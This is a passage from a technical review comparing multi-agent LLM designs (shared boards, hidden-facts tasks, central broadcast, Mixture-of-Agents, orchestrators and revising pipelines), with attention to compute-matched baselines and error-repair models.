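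The comparison did not give the three methods equal compute. On a sample of 50 questions, the board cost about 1.8 times as much to run as direct assignment and 2.3 times as much as retrieval, although all three took between 132 and 145 seconds. The board's score rose when the main agent could take more actions, so extra compute helps on this task, and direct assignment might have matched the board's score with the same budget. A useful control would send every request to every helper by name. If that did as well as the board, the benefit would come from asking more helpers, not from letting them volunteer.

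### LbMAS: communication only through the board

In LbMAS the agents have no memory of their own and no private messages outside the board. For each question, a model first invents some expert roles. Five fixed roles join them: a planner, a critic, a decider, a cleaner and a conflict-resolver. Each agent runs on either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B, chosen at random. The system then repeats a cycle:

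1. A control unit, itself a language model, reads the question and the board and picks the agents for this round.
2. Each chosen agent reads the whole board and adds a message.
3. If the controller has picked the cleaner, it deletes useless or redundant messages. The conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other. They discuss the matter in a private part of the board, and each then posts a new message.
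4. If the decider finds enough on the board, it gives the answer and the cycle stops.

After at most four rounds, every agent gives an answer $a_i$, and the program can choose the one most similar to the rest, which maximises

$$V(a_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(a_i, a_j).$$

LbMAS averaged 81.7% over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The best competing team averaged 80.6%, and a single Qwen agent that reasoned step by step averaged 80.1%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the single Qwen agent scored 76.4% and LbMAS scored 72.8%, probably because LbMAS mixed in Llama, the weaker model. LbMAS scored 78.6% on MATH when all its agents ran Qwen, but with only Llama agents it scored 58.4%, below the 62.2% of a single Llama agent reasoning step by step.

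Han and Zhang did not match compute either. LbMAS used about 9,400 tokens per MATH problem, fewer than most of the other teams did, but they give no figure for the single agent. Their majority vote is also too weak to serve as a control. It scored 39.8% on GSM8K, where one step-by-step agent scored over 94%, so the voters apparently answered without writing out their reasoning. A vote among several step-by-step answers could well have matched LbMAS.

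In one ablation, Han and Zhang removed the control unit and let agents decide for themselves whether to respond. Accuracy changed by about half a point or less, but token use rose to 3–4.5 times its former level. Choosing which agents write therefore saved a lot of compute but did not noticeably improve the answers. In another ablation, the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points on three benchmarks. On the smallest of the three, the drop was a single question, so the case for deletion is weak.

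### When every agent sees the whole question

He and colleagues supplied the missing control, a vote with matched compute. A debate, a shared board and a coordinator, all running Qwen3.5-9B, failed to beat it. They modelled the board on *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, and the six benchmarks covered graduate-level science, long texts, documents as page images, web research, code repair and algebra proofs.

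On the science questions (GPQA-Diamond), all three were within about two points of the vote. On page images, the board was 6.6 points behind and the coordinator 11.2. On code repair, debate was 17 points behind, the coordinator 36 and the board 51. Unhelpful messages alone cannot explain the board's 51-point gap. Unfinished work may account for much of it, because the debaters had to give an answer at the end, whereas a board agent that had recorded nothing by then contributed nothing. The original board system was also built to get more done in a fixed time, which a comparison at equal tokens does not test.

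Results were similar with a stronger model. Four Qwen3.8-27B agents scored 90.9% on GPQA-Diamond with a board and 89.9% with a debate, using about as many tokens as 4.2 independent agents. Neither score was a confirmed improvement over a single agent. He et al. explain that when every agent already has the evidence, a message mostly repeats what its reader knows.

The only addition that consistently beat the vote was a 27B reviewer that chose among the answers of 9B agents after they had worked with a board. It put the team 4 to 13 points ahead of the vote on the four benchmarks where He and colleagues tried it. A 9B reviewer beat the vote only on web research. The 27B reviewer is a better model and uses more compute per token than a 9B agent, so the team's lead is not evidence that the board helped.

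### A hidden-facts example

HiddenBench, a benchmark that Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) introduced in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, contains 65 decisions that no agent can get right from its own information. One of them asks four agents where to evacuate people. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-supplied hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, though it has a driveway too. Each agent has one further fact:

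- Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, by the driveway. No single fact is enough to reach this answer, and Agent 3's fact even seems to favour East Town, since supplies are on the way.

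If each of the four agents posts its conclusion ("East Town has shelter and volunteers, so choose East Town"), an agent that reads all the posts finds unanimous support for East Town but learns nothing about the dam or the fire. Counting the votes or summarising the board cannot recover facts that nobody posted. If each agent posts its fact instead, any agent can work out the answer from four short lines.

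Every fact is needed here, so even a small chance of omission matters more as the team grows. If each agent posts its fact with probability $s$, independently of the others, all $n$ facts reach the board with probability $s^n$. With $s = 0.8$, this is 0.41 for four agents and 0.21 for seven. Li and colleagues found a similar decline with GPT-4.1. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although these results come from only seven and five tasks, respectively.

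People make the same mistake. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew.

### Facts and arguments on HiddenBench

He and colleagues gave these tasks to four Qwen3.8-27B agents under different rules. The unit of budget is one independent agent holding one member's share of the facts, as on the equal-budget ladder.

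| What the agents exchange | Accuracy | Budget, in agents | Pass@n at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion on a board | 0.369 | 8.6 | 0.700 |
| Answers and reasons, two-round debate | 0.688 | 8.8 | 0.703 |
| The same, three rounds and a hint that facts are split | 0.841 | 11.1 | 0.732 |
| Everyone's facts, with free comments | 0.881 | 7.9 | 0.691 |
| Own facts only | 0.959 | 6.2 | 0.649 |
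| Facts with comments, plus forwarding | 0.972 | 6.0 | 0.644 |
| One agent with every fact, equal budget | 0.942 | | |

Each task has three options, so the discussion board did little better than guessing. It still beat the vote, but voting is easy to beat when the facts are split among the agents. Debate may have done better than the board because agents had to read each other's messages before answering, whereas agents using the board had to decide to look.

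Forwarding facts was more accurate than debate and used less compute. It also exceeded pass@n with the 9B and 35B models. Compared with a two-round debate whose agents knew the facts were split, its accuracy was 55 points higher at 9B, 37 at 35B and 18 at 27B.

Comments seem to do some harm even to agents that have all the facts. In one record from the run with free comments, an argument misled such an agent. But the combined design scored highest, so arguments may do less harm when agents also receive the facts separately.

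Li and colleagues had already traced the problem to what agents post. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% with ordinary discussion. When the program added everything an agent knew to its first message, the score rose to 92.6%, so the agents could reason from the facts once they had them. With a secretary that summarised the discussion after each round, the score reached only 24.1%, because the secretary could summarise only what agents had posted. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more from the secretary, reaching 71.3%. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 46.7% when told to share all their information.

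In fact forwarding, the program held a list of the task's facts, rejected any forwarded line that was not on it, and labelled each message with the owners of the facts inside. This help is unavailable in most real tasks. Li and colleagues tested a looser rule that needs no list. For two rounds, each agent posts one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and votes. GPT-4.1 scored 80.0% this way, and two Gemini models scored 72.7% and 74.3%.

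The most important result for choosing an arrangement is in the last row of the table, where one agent with all the facts did about as well as the team that forwarded them. The difference of 0.017 is about one task in 65. If all the facts can go into a single prompt, putting them there is simpler than building a board. A board is worth considering when they cannot, for example because there are too many to read or they are behind different access rights.

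HiddenBench also makes open discussion look worse than it would on many real tasks. Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed when they had only their own facts and succeeded when they had all the facts. In ordinary work, the facts everyone shares do not always point to the wrong answer.

### Dividing a large collection

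Each of DocSweep's 128 questions needs facts from several documents in a collection that all the agents can search, but an agent may take only 12 actions, too few to open every relevant document. He and colleagues again used four 27B agents. When the agents organised themselves through a shared board, they claimed documents there but still opened some of the same ones, and the team scored 0.200. A designed team, in which three agents each read an assigned share and a fourth combined their notes, scored 0.930. A team that followed a division of labour the model had written beforehand scored 0.861. Each team used as many tokens as four to five independent agents.

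At equal tokens, assigning the reading made far more difference than having a board. But the independent agents had little chance of doing well, because He and colleagues included a question only if a single agent limited to 12 actions answered it correctly in at most one of four attempts. Pass@n was therefore only about 0.17. Each question also had to be answerable by a reader that opened all the relevant documents. The result shows that dividing the reading works when each agent has a tight limit, but it doesn't show whether four agents with 12 actions each are better than one agent with 48.

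### Hubs that agents form themselves

He and colleagues returned to HiddenBench to test whether agents can work out such an organisation without instructions. They allowed each agent to read only one message from another agent. Agents could give this allowance away, so one agent could collect enough allowances to read every fact and then post an analysis for the others.

| Organisation | Accuracy | Budget, in agents |
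|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 0.496 | 20.3 |
| Transfers allowed | 0.677 | 21.3 |
| Transfers and a planning round | 0.822 | 18.3 |
| Hub assigned by the designer | 0.863 | 11.3 |
| Prompt the model wrote from the rules | 0.879 | 9.2 |

A hub formed in about a third of the runs with transfers, and accuracy rose by 18 points. All these teams beat the vote, but of the first four, only the designed hub reliably exceeded pass@n. The last row comes from a slightly smaller set of tasks and a separate batch, so its small lead over the designed hub means little.

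Self-organised teams used almost twice as many tokens as teams with an assigned hub. In the version with a planning round, coordination took about two thirds of all tokens. Agents spent roughly a quarter of the total on waiting and most of the remaining coordination tokens on negotiating transfers. Some of the waiting occurred because the experiment held back answers until step 16 unless an analysis had arrived. Four of five other models never formed a hub, and the fifth did so in only 4.5% of runs. When He and colleagues capped the allowance so that no agent could read everything, the 27B agents passed facts along in relays and scored 0.689. A designed relay scored 0.802 with about a quarter of the tokens.

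### Posting and looking again

A shared store does not help if agents do not write to it, or if they read it only before the useful entry arrives. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. They gave four agents a common store, which the instructions described to each agent as its own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents needed each other's result because each could calculate the digit sum of only one of two numbers, and the answer was the product of both sums. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system.

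With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in the original system and 47 of 50 in the rebuilt one. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, this didn't happen in any run in either system, so the answers travelled through the shared store.

The instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting" made almost as much difference. Removing it cut the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both systems. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner typically wrote a result one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in one system and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after their partner had written. Without it, none did, and fewer agents wrote anything.

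Other models failed earlier, when they needed to write to the store. Gemini 3.7 Flash never stored its half of the calculation in 100 runs of the original system, but it solved all 50 runs in which Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing values in the store beforehand. The instructions for a shared board should therefore tell agents to post intermediate results and to check it again before answering.

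The store also needs a clear naming scheme. With the second researcher's wording, GPT-5 nano agents read another agent's entry 76 times, but in 61 of those cases the reader was returning to a key it had used itself, which another agent had overwritten. Recording the author of each entry makes such collisions visible. Judging by this study, baseline voters that share a cache or a working directory may not be independent, even if nobody told them about each other.

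### Stale entries, early posts and reading cost

If the parts agent in the gearbox team posts that two spacers are on the bench and the worker then fits one, the post becomes wrong, but later agents will still read it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) warns that a store that agents can only add to will collect duplicates, outdated advice and contradictions. When several agents write at once, one may also act on an entry that another is replacing. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) noted in March that nobody had formally defined consistency for such stores. By June, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cited a first machine-checked attempt at a definition.

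Leaving contradictory entries for readers to sort out is risky. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which something an assistant remembers about a user is no longer true, found that models could recognise an outdated memory and still not act on the update. Resolving the conflict when the new entry arrived worked substantially better. The benchmark tests a single assistant's memory, but a team's board has the same problem, with more writers adding entries.

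Deleting old posts can also lose useful information. Agent 3's fact about the supply truck looks irrelevant until agent 4 posts the one about the fire, and an overly aggressive cleanup might have removed it by then. The service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) marks an outdated entry as inactive when a newer one contradicts it. This keeps the old entry on record and shows readers which one is current.

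Early posts can also have too much influence. In *When Order Matters* (2026), one strong and two weak agents debated in turn. The strong agent's influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points greater when it spoke first than when it spoke last, and accuracy was higher too. In *CalBench* (2026), however, where agents negotiate meeting times, the first speaker often set the terms, but its schedule was not detectably better than the others'.

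He and colleagues observed convergence directly when they asked groups of 16 agents, with and without a shared board, to find contradictions planted in software documentation. Individual agents found more contradictions with a board, but the group as a whole reported fewer distinct pairs of passages, because its members settled on what someone had published first. The board's search tool may have encouraged this. It ranks messages by relevance, scaled so that the best match scores 1, plus a weight that grows with each citation. Leaving aside a slow decay, two citations add 0.51, so an old message cited twice with relevance 0.6 ranks above a new, uncited one with relevance 1. The effect would be smaller if each agent wrote a first draft before any of them read the board.

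Reading cost grows faster than the board. If agents write one after another, $m$ posts of $a$ tokens on a question of $q$ tokens require

$$(m+1)\,q + \frac{m(m+1)}{2}\,a$$

input tokens, including a final evaluator that reads everything. With the question and posts from the token ledger, going from four posts to sixteen raises this from 13,000 to 74,800 tokens. In LbMAS, input made up 78% of all tokens on MATH even with a cleaner and a controller.

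## Central broadcast: one hub, many parallel replies

On a shared board, an early post can sway everyone who reads it. Central broadcast avoids this because no agent sees another's reply. People also use "hub" for an *orchestrator*, which looks the same in a diagram, with one agent in the middle and arrows to the rest. But an orchestrator gives each worker a different part of the task, while central broadcast sends every agent the same task to get several independent replies.

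Suppose a factory worker wants a plan for rebuilding a gearbox. The plan has four parts, and an agent needs 10 seconds for each. A hub needs 5 seconds to split the task and another 5 to merge the replies.

| | One agent | Central broadcast | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each agent writes | all four parts | all four parts | one part |
| Time to the answer | 40 s | 45 s | 20 s |
| Total working time | 40 s | 165 s | 50 s |
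| If one agent fails | no plan | three full plans remain | a quarter of the plan is missing |

Broadcast is slower than one agent and does four times the work, but it gives the hub four full plans to compare. An orchestrator saves time and gives each worker a separate context, so the team can read more than a single context would hold.

Splitting a task does not alone make the answer more accurate. If an agent gets each part of a four-part plan right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the whole plan is right with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$, whether one agent writes all four parts or four agents write one each. If each handover also has a 5% chance of losing a necessary detail, the probability falls to $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$. An orchestrator therefore improves accuracy only when the workers do their parts better than a single agent would, for instance because one agent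 would have too much to read.

A broadcasting hub may discard a correct reply, but it has the whole question and can compare the replies. An orchestrator has only one reply for each part of the question, so it may never detect what a worker left out.

### Selecting, voting and writing a synthesis

A hub can merge replies by selecting one, by counting votes, or by writing a *synthesis*, a new answer that draws on all of them. Of the three, only a synthesis can exceed pass@n. Suppose three agents say which spacer to fit, which way its bevelled edge faces and how tightly to fasten the cover, and each makes one mistake:

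| Reply | Spacer | Bevel | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | thin | outward (wrong) | 5 N·m |
| B | thick (wrong) | inward | 5 N·m |
| C | thin | inward | 8 N·m (wrong) |

Each of these replies is wrong, so selecting one or voting on whole replies gives a wrong answer. A hub that takes the majority answer on each item writes "thin, inward, 5 N·m", which is correct.

Now suppose A and B are right about everything, while C recommends the thick spacer and falsely claims that a revised manual calls for it instead of the thin spacer. A vote gives the right answer by two to one, but a hub may accept C's answer because it looks better informed. A synthesis can go wrong even when every reply is right. If one reply fills a 4 mm gap with a single 4 mm spacer and another fills it with two 2 mm spacers, a hub may combine them, and the worker then gets instructions to fit 8 mm of spacers.

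When answers have a fixed form, a program can merge the replies in the first example. If agents get each of the three items right with probability 0.8, independently, a single reply is entirely right with probability 0.51. A separate majority vote on each item raises that probability to 0.72 and needs no extra model call.

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a *Mixture-of-Agents*, in which several models (the proposers) answer an instruction and a hub reads their replies and writes a new one. The hub's prompt includes a warning that some replies may be wrong and an instruction not to simply copy them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions, this synthesis scored clearly higher than having a model pick the best reply. The score is a win rate against reference answers, judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length.

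The result depended heavily on which model served as the hub. With the same six proposers, the team scored 61.3% when the hub was Qwen1.5-110B, 52.9% with WizardLM, 45.0% with Llama 3 70B and 41.5% with DBRX. WizardLM, the best of the six at answering alone, scored 51.3% with one call, which was higher than the seven-call teams with Llama 3 or DBRX as the hub. It was not the best at merging, however, so an experimenter should test a model on merging before choosing it as the hub.

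### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Wang and colleagues also found that variety helped. Replies from six different models led to a score of 61.3%, compared with 56.7% for six replies from one model. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite with the same benchmark and hub. Six replies from WizardLM, the strongest proposer, led to a score of 65.7%, while one reply from each of the six models led to 59.1%.

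The two results probably differ because the researchers repeated different models. As Li and colleagues point out, the earlier paper does not name the model in its repeated-sampling test. But its table of proposers gives the same 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B, so the test probably used that model. The table also gives 63.8% for WizardLM, which is higher than the mixture's 61.3%. The 2024 results already suggested that repeating the best model could beat mixing.

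Li and colleagues then tried three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures of six replies, always with the general-knowledge model as the hub, and compared them with six replies from the best model for each task.

| | Knowledge (MMLU) | Code (CRUX) | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one call | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
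| Best mixture for each task | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Best model six times, general model as hub | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Best model six times and as hub | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

On code and mathematics, choosing the right model mattered more than merging its replies. Every mixture did worse than one call to the specialist. In mathematics, having the specialist merge six of its own replies gained only 0.2 points over that single call.

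This is strong evidence for using a router. If questions from the three tasks arrived in equal numbers, a router that always picked the right specialist would score 61.7% with one answering call per question, while the best mixture scored 60.0% with seven calls. A real router would make some mistakes, but multiple-choice questions, Python functions and competition problems are easy to tell apart. Without routing, the best mixture narrowly beat the 59.7% scored by six replies from the coding model, the best all-rounder.

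To find out why mixing models often hurt, Li and colleagues varied the proposers and the randomness of their output in about 70 combinations. They related each team's score to the average accuracy of its proposers and the diversity of their replies. On code, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy went with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 for diversity. Both helped on all three tasks, but accuracy always had the larger effect. Adding a weaker model brings in some diversity but lowers average accuracy, so it usually lowers the team's score.

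Mixing models is a better trade when their abilities are similar. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B scored 66.4% and 66.2% on MMLU alone. With Qwen as the hub, six Llama replies led to 71.3%, six Qwen replies to 69.0%, and three of each to 70.7%. The single-model scores gave no clear reason to repeat one model over the other, so the mixture would have been a reasonable choice.

Repeating one model is central broadcast among copies, and Li and colleagues found that it can help. The gain over a single reply was 12.6 points for WizardLM, but only 1.8 and 2.6 points for two much higher-scoring models that merged their own replies. The single model made only one call, so none of these gains was measured at equal compute. The main comparisons also omit a majority vote, which would have been easy to take on the multiple-choice, code and mathematics questions. They therefore don't show that a hub's synthesis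 is better than counting the answers.

### An orchestrator for research

Research tasks are often easy to split because agents can look into different aspects of a question separately. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes the orchestrator behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, which search in parallel. Anthropic describes search as compression, in which each subagent explores its aspect in its own context and condenses what it finds for the lead agent.

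With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used far more compute. Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. If those averages apply to similar tasks, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

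The extra tokens could explain much of the improvement. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained about 80% of the variation in performance. A compute-matched control would give one Opus agent four times the tokens, or merge the reports of about four independent Opus agents. The single agent might not be able to use all those tokens, because four times as many search results may not fit in one context. That would be an advantage of splitting the work, but a single agent that condenses its notes as it goes might do as well.

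Anthropic recommended such systems for valuable tasks with a lot of parallel work, more information than one context can hold, or many complex tools. It advised against them when all agents need the same context or their work has many dependencies, citing most coding as an example. That advice reflects the models of mid-2025, which Anthropic said were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

### A central team that serves customers

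Customer service has many such dependencies, since what an agent should do next usually depends on what the customer just said. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a central team on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, in which another model plays the customer. An orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed data, and a policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules. The baseline was a single agent with the same model and all the tools.

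The team shared one limit per conversation on output tokens, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents. Yang and Shi first ran the single agent without a limit, then set the team's limit at four times the single agent's 75th-percentile use. This was more than the single agent had used in any calibration conversation. They did not count input tokens because the single agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have counted repeated prompts.

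The team did worse in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, the weighted average loss was 28 points (95% interval 12 to 44). With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, success fell from 91.3% to 10.7%. The team also lost in both combinations where a rule from an earlier study of 260 configurations predicted it would win.

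Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for about three quarters of the average loss. In three combinations, Yang and Shi also ran the team without a token limit. They added a single agent that planned and reviewed each step in one context, with the same token allowance as the limited team, to separate the effect of planning from that of dividing the work.

| | One agent | One agent that plans and reviews | Team with limit | Team without limit |
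|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 34.7% |
| Telecom, GPT-5 nano | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 44.0% |

Without a limit, the team matched the plain single agent on the first set of tasks, but its median conversation used 5.5 times as many tokens. The planning agent used about five times as many tokens as the plain agent and was not reliably better than it either. With the same allowance, though, the planning agent beat the team on both sets of telecom tasks, so planning alone does not explain the team's losses there.

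Part of the loss comes from a flaw in this particular team, whose orchestrator never saw the database agent's list of tools or the format for calling them. Of the orchestrator's orders to change data, the database agent carried out only a quarter exactly as written and refused or diverted 41%. About 13% of the orders named a tool that did not exist. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the tool list in a small trial with 18 orders, the share carried out as written rose to 72%, but they did not repeat the full experiment. The planning agent could see the tools, which may partly explain its lead over the team. A better-designed orchestrator might lose by much less.

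The extra agents also did not clearly reduce wrongful changes to the database, which occurred in 55 of the single agent's 1,950 conversations and 43 of the team's, a difference that could easily be chance. Failures to make any needed change rose from 126 with the single agent to 268 with the team, not counting conversations that ran out of tokens. The team cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent, including the cost of the simulated customer.

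One result favoured the team, which gained 10 points on the airline tasks with GPT-5 nano when a different model played the customer. This was one of many comparisons, and the change from the first customer model was not statistically significant. In this setting, the orchestrator's workers acted between the customer's messages and mostly one after another, so the team had the overhead of a hub but little chance to save time through parallel work.

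### Agreement among up to 100 agents

A central exchange of messages can help a great deal in some tasks where agents have to agree with one another. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, tested this with MAFBench, a benchmark for the software that connects agents. (A later version of the paper is titled *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*.) They ran teams of 4, 8, 16, 50 and 100 agents on coordination tasks and changed only who could read whose messages. The networks included a chain, a hierarchy, several sparse networks and a fully connected one, in which every agent reads every other agent's messages.

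Only the fully connected teams reached consensus consistently as the number of agents grew. These are the figures for the consensus task, whether or not the team succeeded:

| Network | Rounds, 50 / 100 agents | Tokens, millions | Runtime, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have many links) | 11 / 11 | 2.8 / 5.7 | 372 / 733 |
| Small-world (mostly local links) | 11 / 15 | 2.9 / 10.7 | 378 / 1,010 |
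| Hierarchy | 13 / 15 | 3.1 / 8.3 | 402 / 959 |
| Fully connected | 3 / 3 | 1.2 / 2.6 | 228 / 922 |

Orogat and colleagues allowed $2D + 1$ rounds, where $D$ is the largest number of links separating any two agents. The reported rounds match that allowance, so the three rounds don't measure how quickly the agents agreed. A fully connected network has $D = 1$ and gets three rounds, while a chain of 16 agents has $D = 15$ and gets 31. Chains of 50 and 100 agents would have needed more than 40 rounds, so the experiment left them out, and their failure at that size is an assumption.

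Runtime did not follow token use closely. With 100 agents, the fully connected team used less than half as many tokens as the scale-free one but took 26% longer. On another agreement task, choosing a leader, the same fully connected team used slightly more tokens than the scale-free one but finished in 515 seconds, compared with 922. Each configuration ran only once, so differences in runtime may reflect conditions at the time of the run.

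The fully connected network was only a stand-in for a central hub. With 100 agents, each reads up to 99 messages per round, or 9,900 in total. A real hub could collect 99 messages and send one summary back to each agent, or 198 in total. That would probably be enough for agreement and would save a great deal of reading, but every agent would then depend on the summary. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer. On a task in which agents had to form pairs, the fully connected team of 50 scored 0.24, against 0.68 for the scale-free network and 0.80 for the hierarchy, though the fully connected team had far fewer rounds.

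MAFBench also shows that a central mediator need not be slow. The longest delay it recorded on a trivial question, almost half a minute, was with Concordia, a framework for social simulations in which a "game master" decides the result of every agent's action. Orogat and colleagues built a minimal system with the same kind of mediator, and it took about 0.5 seconds, as long as a direct call to the model. Concordia's delay came from its additional narration and record-keeping.

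### When the hub fails, repeats work or runs out of room

Every answer passes through the hub, so its failures affect the whole team. If a hub ruins 10% of merges that should have succeeded, the team cannot exceed 90%, however many agents it adds. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model in Yang and Shi's experiment, solved 94.7% of telecom tasks alone. As an orchestrator, it produced an unreadable plan in 56% of its planning calls, and its team solved 23.3% of the tasks. With broadcast, the program can keep the original replies and return the most common one if the hub times out or writes something unusable. An orchestrator's workers each do only part of the task, so if the orchestrator failed, another agent would have to merge their work.

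Broadcast repeats work by design. This is useful only if the replies differ, and at a temperature near zero they mostly won't. An orchestrator should avoid repetition, but it can start too many workers or give them overlapping parts. According to Willison's extracts from Anthropic's account, early versions of the research system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Assigning each subagent a definite share of the work helps, as it did in DocSweep.

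The hub can also run out of context. If its context holds $L$ tokens, the question takes $q$, and each reply and the final answer take $a$, the number of replies it can merge at once is at most

$$n = \frac{L - q}{a} - 1.$$

A hub with an 8,192-token context and a 2,000-token question can merge 19 replies of 300 tokens but only 3 of 1,500. Li and colleagues met this limit with Gemma 2 models, whose 8,192-token context had room for only four replies. An orchestrator's context may also fill as reports come in over a long task. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan outside its context at the start, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

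Li and colleagues avoided the limit by merging replies a few at a time. Three of their hub's six slots hold copies of the current synthesis, to give it more weight, and the other three hold new replies. On MMLU and CRUX this was about as accurate as merging everything at once. But merging 30 replies this way takes nine or ten calls in a row, which loses much of the time saved by generating replies in parallel. Merging groups of six in parallel and then merging the five results would take only two steps. Either way, each additional merge could drop a correct answer, and in Li and colleagues' tests with 6 to 30 replies, adding more replies sometimes lowered accuracy.

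## Staged pipelines: refinement and inherited error

A staged pipeline passes a single answer from stage to stage, so later stages have no other answers to check an early mistake against, whereas a hub can compare several replies. Whether a later stage can correct the mistake depends on whether the stages divide the task or each revise a whole answer.

In a pipeline that divides the task, each stage does a different part. One agent might copy measurements from a gearbox manual, the next calculate which spacer fits, and the last write the instructions. If the first agent copies 4 mm as 5 mm, the second can name the wrong spacer even if its calculation is correct. In a pipeline that revises, every stage receives a complete answer and may change any part of it. A later agent can then correct an earlier one's choice of spacer, but it can also replace a correct choice with a wrong one.

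### Repairing and spoiling an answer

A simple model covers both possibilities. Let $c(k)$ be the probability that the answer is correct after $k$ stages, $e$ the chance that a stage spoils a correct answer, and $r$ the chance that it repairs a wrong one. Then

$$c(k+1) = c(k)(1-e) + (1-c(k))\,r.$$

The first term covers correct answers that stay correct, and the second covers wrong answers that the stage repairs. The table starts from a correct answer, so $c(0) = 1$.

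| $e$ | $r$ | After 1 stage | After 3 stages | After 10 stages | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 95.0% | 85.7% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 95.0% | 87.1% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 95.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

A pipeline that only divides the task is close to the first row, because no later stage redoes the earlier work. With some repair, accuracy settles at a level that depends only on the two rates:

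$$c(k) = c^* + (1-e-r)^k\,[c(0) - c^*], \qquad c^* = \frac{r}{e+r}.$$

If the first draft is more accurate than $c^*$, revision makes it worse. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same threshold for rounds of communication between agents. With $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.3$, another stage raises a draft's chance of being correct from 70% to 75.5%, but lowers it from 95% to 91.8%. Accuracy falls in the second case because right answers outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, while the stage is only six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

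*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this equation on eight models that revised their own answers for five rounds. Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round, and the predicted accuracy closely followed the measured accuracy on a range of datasets. When they added a perfect verifier, so that the model never changed a correct answer to a wrong one, accuracy approached 100%. Few tasks have a perfect verifier, but a test suite for code or a lookup in a parts list can partly substitute for one.

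The model treats $r$ as constant, which is unlikely if some errors are much harder to repair than others. Suppose half of the initial wrong answers cannot be repaired, and each stage repairs 60% of the repairable ones that remain. The first stage then repairs 30% of all the wrong answers, but the second repairs only 17% of those left. A designer who measures $r$ on the first revision may therefore overestimate how many errors the fifth will repair.

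### Repair rates in a real pipeline

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repairs and spoiled answers on multiple-choice questions. The pipeline had a planner, an executor and a critic, but each gave a complete answer, so it was a revising pipeline.

The published rates are shares of all answers, not $r$ and $e$. They match whole numbers of answers on one benchmark, the AGIEval exam questions. As the executor, Claude Sonnet repaired 79 of 789 answers and spoiled 2. The planners' error rates imply that about 161 of the 789 were wrong when they arrived, so $r$ was about 0.49 and $e$ about 0.003. In the same position, GPT-4o repaired 12 of 526 answers and spoiled 7, so its $r$ was about 0.08 and its $e$ about 0.02.

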